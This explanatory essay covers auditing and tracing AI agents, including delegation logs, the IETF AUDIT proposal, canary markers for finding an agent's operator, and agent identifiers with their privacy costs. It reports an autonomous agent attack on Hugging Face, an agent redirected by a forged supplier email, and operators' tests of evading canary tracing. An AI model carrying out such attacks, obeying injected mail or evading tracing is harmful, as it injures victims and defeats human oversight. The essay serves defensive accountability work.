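The answers depend on how the agent connected. It may have used a delegated token of its own, or it may have worked in Alice's browser, inside the session that began when she logged in:

| Question | Log entry with a delegated token | Log entry with Alice's own session |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | `alice-4821` | `alice-4821` |
| Which agent acted? | `invoice-agent` | Missing |
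| Under what grant? | `suppliers:write`, until 10:00 | Missing |
| With what result? | Account number changed | Account number changed |

As with impersonation, the entry from Alice's session gives the investigator no reason to look for an agent. There is no grant to record because the session carries all of her rights. In both entries, her name shows only whose access the request used. The log can show whether she asked for the change only if it includes a reference to her instruction.

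The log should also contain the grant and the policy as they stood at 09:42, since an administrator may have changed both by November. It should include refused requests too, because they show whether a control worked. A gateway can record that it allowed a request, and under which policy, but it may not have data on what the request achieved. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway whose log records the person, the agent, the decision and the policy. The investigator still needs the application's own records to learn the business outcome, such as whether money moved.

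A single browser session can break the record of a longer chain of delegation. If Alice's agent passes a job to another agent that logs in with a browser cookie, the last service never receives the tokens from the earlier steps, even if they are all valid. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on this case in reply to an IETF proposal on audit records.

### The AUDIT proposal

That proposal is called AUDIT, for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a design in which the user's software, the agent and each service record their own part in a task. They propose four kinds of record:

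- **Interaction records** hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** hold calls to tools and services, as observed where the call took effect.
- **Delegation records** hold who gave authority to whom, with its scope and conditions.
- **Authorization transition records** hold changes in what the agent may do, such as an approval or a revocation.

Each record carries an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to it. With invented values, and leaving out the task identifier, the investigator might find:

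```text
09:40  int-001   Alice: "Update our supplier records from today's mail"
09:41  act-455   invoice-agent reads message 88213        parent: int-001
09:41  auth-012  Alice approves suppliers:write           parent: int-001
09:42  act-456   invoice-agent changes account number     parent: int-001
```

Alice asked for an update and approved the wider access, but she never chose the account number. The last record would still name her as the person the agent acted for. The agent had just read message 88213, so the investigator would look there next and might find a forged notice from the supplier. The records show the order of events, which is good evidence of the cause but not proof.

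When several companies take part, their requests have to include the identifiers, in a token or in a field of the web request. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. With linked records, an auditor could start from the user's request and look for the first step where "cheap" was dropped. Without them, the user can't tell which of the three companies' agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

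An agent's own records are poor evidence in its operator's favour, because the operator could have altered them. The design therefore treats the agent as untrusted and compares its records with those of the services it called. It also uses a transparency log, a list that whoever runs it can add to but can't remove entries from unnoticed. The recording system sends the log a signed digest of each record and gets back a receipt. The digest exposes any later edits to the record.

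Traefik Labs' gateway uses a similar log and adds witnesses, which are separately run programs that check the log's signed summaries. The company says this lets an outsider detect a rewritten history even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key, according to Help Net Security. A transparency log can't reveal that a record was false from the start. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when everyone involved colludes.

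The draft is at an early stage, and its field names are placeholders. Its text makes the user the subject of every token in a task, but its sample token has the agent as the subject. An investigator who searched the subject field for Alice's name would miss that entry. The sample action record has a field for the operation but not for its result.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for an exploratory meeting, aiming to form a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, with no reason recorded in the request's public history. She and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of solution drafts and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter, and ten minutes for the formal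 questions to the room. Such a session can lead to a working group, but the September architecture is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

### When the agent presents no identity

All of this assumes the agent identified itself to somebody. Suppose instead that an unknown agent sends the supplier's support desk hundreds of abusive messages. The supplier has the messages, the sending accounts and some network addresses, but these may not lead to the person who runs the agent. If the agent uses a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that company (the vendor) logs every model call and the customer account that made it. But the vendor can't see what the agent did with the model's output, and has no efficient way to match the supplier's complaint to the right session.

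*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this split with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running, and that evaluation turned out to be the source of the attack. Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing whose it was, but nothing in the traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

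Investigators can make such connections by hand, as they do for human attackers. Chocron and colleagues' concern is that each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents much faster. They propose to connect the two sides with a marker, which they call a canary:

1. The supplier reports the messages to an authority that vendors recognise, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
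2. The authority replies to the agent and includes an invented case number, `RMA-7T4Q19`.
3. The agent's harness passes the reply to the model, so the number enters the vendor's log.
4. The authority asks each participating vendor to search for the number in the few minutes around the reply.
5. A vendor that finds it can identify the session and the account, then warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve the evidence for a court.

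The authority has to put the marker where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent reads replies. If it doesn't, the authority has to predict which page or file the agent will read next and put the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

In the tests, the search recovered every code the researchers placed in a conversation or in a practice server's responses. Codes on web pages sometimes failed to reach the model, because software often strips or summarises a page first. A phone agent's speech recognition could also garble a code. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of marker, based on ordinary properties of the content, such as a caller's mood and way of talking.

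Many callers are angry, so one property identifies nobody. The authority secretly picks a set K of k properties and writes content that has all of them. The vendor runs a classifier on every session in the time window. If F is the set of properties it detects in a session, the session counts as a match when

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

which means that at least m of the chosen properties are present. A higher m produces fewer false matches but misses more of the marked sessions. The last column below applies the measured rates to 100,000 unrelated sessions:

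| Kind of agent | k | m | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched | False matches in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversation | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web reading | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web reading | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

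A large vendor may have more sessions than that running at once. Even with the strict settings, the one real match could be in a list with hundreds of innocent customers. The vendor ranks the list by the number of properties found, which helps, but a match of this kind justifies investigating a customer, not suspending them. A random code is much stronger evidence, since an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain it.

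These rates come from simulations. A model generated the conversations, and the figures for hacking exercises rest on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The search did worse against operators who tried to avoid tracing. In the hardest of these tests, with five properties and the same thresholds, the detection rate was 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking exercises and 19.2% for conversations.

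The method can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own computers. It also fails if the vendor has deleted the log or won't search it. Even an honest vendor may have nothing to search because it agreed not to keep a customer's prompts. In the Hugging Face case, the agents belonged to the vendor itself, so a search limited to customers' accounts would presumably have missed them.

A successful search identifies an account, but tracing that account to a person may take more work. If the account belongs to a company whose assistant has a million users, that company has to search its own records next. If a stranger's email had redirected Alice's agent, the search would lead to her employer, which could stop the agent, but not to the stranger. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorized parties, keep a record of them, and review each match before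 acting on it.

### Identifiers assigned in advance

If every agent carried an identifier tied to a responsible person, a victim could trace the agent to that person without a vendor's logs, even if the agent's operator hosted its own model. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, which its controller creates from a public key without asking a registrar. A signed delegation then binds the agent's actions to an accountable human for a limited time. They argue that a central registrar is a poor fit because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed, on platforms that share no registrar.

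Some governments favour central schemes for identifying agents. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents. It also reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that China has announced a unified identity management framework for all agents, as part of its first national standard on how agents connect.

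Either kind of identifier, like a Web Bot Auth signature, helps only when the agent presents it, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has no reason to. Services could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, which is hard when an agent works in its user's browser. Registration also doesn't keep out a determined attacker. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that such an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so an identifier is of little use unless it is linked to a person.

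Advance identifiers are therefore most useful when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake. If Alice's agent sends the supplier a hundred copies of one order, an identifier lets the supplier reach somebody who can stop it within minutes. A marker search would be slow and excessive for a mistake like this.

### What tracing reveals about a person

An identifier that helps a victim trace an agent's action back to Alice also helps anyone who wants to study her. Websites have long tracked what people look at, but an agent's requests can reveal what its user is trying to achieve. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but if the airline,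 the pharmacy and the recruiter all receive the same identifier for her agent, they or a data broker could use it to combine their records.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design creates this risk. The identifier that links the records of a task also links the user's activity across services. The information passed to another company can reveal who took part earlier, roughly how large the task was and how its steps were connected. They point out that people already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts.

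One remedy is to give each service a different identifier. An authorization server with a secret key S could compute

ID(service) = HMAC(S, user, service)

using the same function as macaroons. The airline would always receive one value for Alice and the pharmacy another, and neither could convert its value into the other's. Each could still recognise a returning customer or block one who had misbehaved. They could no longer discover by themselves that the same agent had defrauded them both. An investigator would have to ask the authorization server to connect the records, and that server would hold the complete picture of Alice's activity that the services had lost. The protection also disappears if she gives both companies the same email address.

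Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two variations. The task identifier could be encrypted so that only a named auditor can read it. Or a company could replace its part of the delegation chain with a meaningless value when a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to that value itself. The supplier would then learn that Alice's company had sent the agent, but not which employee or which other agents were involved. If the company lost its records or refused to open them, nobody could trace the action further than the company. That seems acceptable where a contract already makes the company responsible for its agents.

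With selective disclosure, the agent carries a credential that contains several facts about Alice and reveals only those a service needs. In a common method, the issuer computes a digest of each fact combined with a random number, then signs the list of digests. To prove that Alice is over 18, the agent sends the service that fact and its random number. The service recomputes the digest and checks that it is in the signed list. It can't work out the other facts by trying likely values, because it lacks their random numbers.

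The service's log then contains only what the agent disclosed. If the agent exceeded a spending limit in the credential without having disclosed it, the shop can truthfully say it didn't know about the limit. Alice can reveal the limit later, and the issuer's signature proves that it was there. But she controls that evidence and is unlikely to reveal anything that counts against her. Two services that receive the same signed list can also use it to link her activity, so the agent needs a fresh credential for each. The request itself may also help identify Alice, for example when the agent has to tell an airline about her wheelchair.

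A service may not need to identify Alice. As Flanagan points out, an agent can prove that it has the authority to act without naming the person who granted it. A furniture shop could accept a credential that reads "may spend up to 400 euros, valid today" from an issuer it trusts. This doesn't work when the decision depends on the person's own rights. The payroll system has to identify the request as Alice's before it can refuse her the salary list.

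Without a name, the shop can't hold a customer directly responsible. If the customer's credentials are different each time, it also can't block someone who has cheated it before. It has to go to the issuer, who may have kept a record of who received the credential. If the issuer kept no record, nobody can trace the purchase, and the shop has to protect itself another way, such as by taking payment first. Ramil and colleagues propose committing collateral to an agent's actions in advance, which could compensate a victim even if nobody finds the culprit, but could do little about harm such as a leaked ledger.

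Payment cards are a partial precedent, because the bank holds the customer's details and settles many disputes without the shop having to investigate anyone. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told a conference in 2026 that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, Biometric Update reports. Frances Zelazny of Prove, an identity company, replied that cards aren't strongly bound to an identity. She proposed tying the account to a biometric, which would make disputes easier to settle but give the account provider a permanent link to the customer's body.

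For ordinary purchases, the best of these compromises seems to be a separate identifier for each service, with the issuer holding the link to the person. A court can still have the purchase traced, but the shops can't combine their records by identifier alone. Chocron and colleagues' search discloses even less in normal use, since agents don't have to identify their operators to the services they visit. However, it requires vendors to keep every customer's prompts for a while, linked to an account, in case somebody needs to search them.
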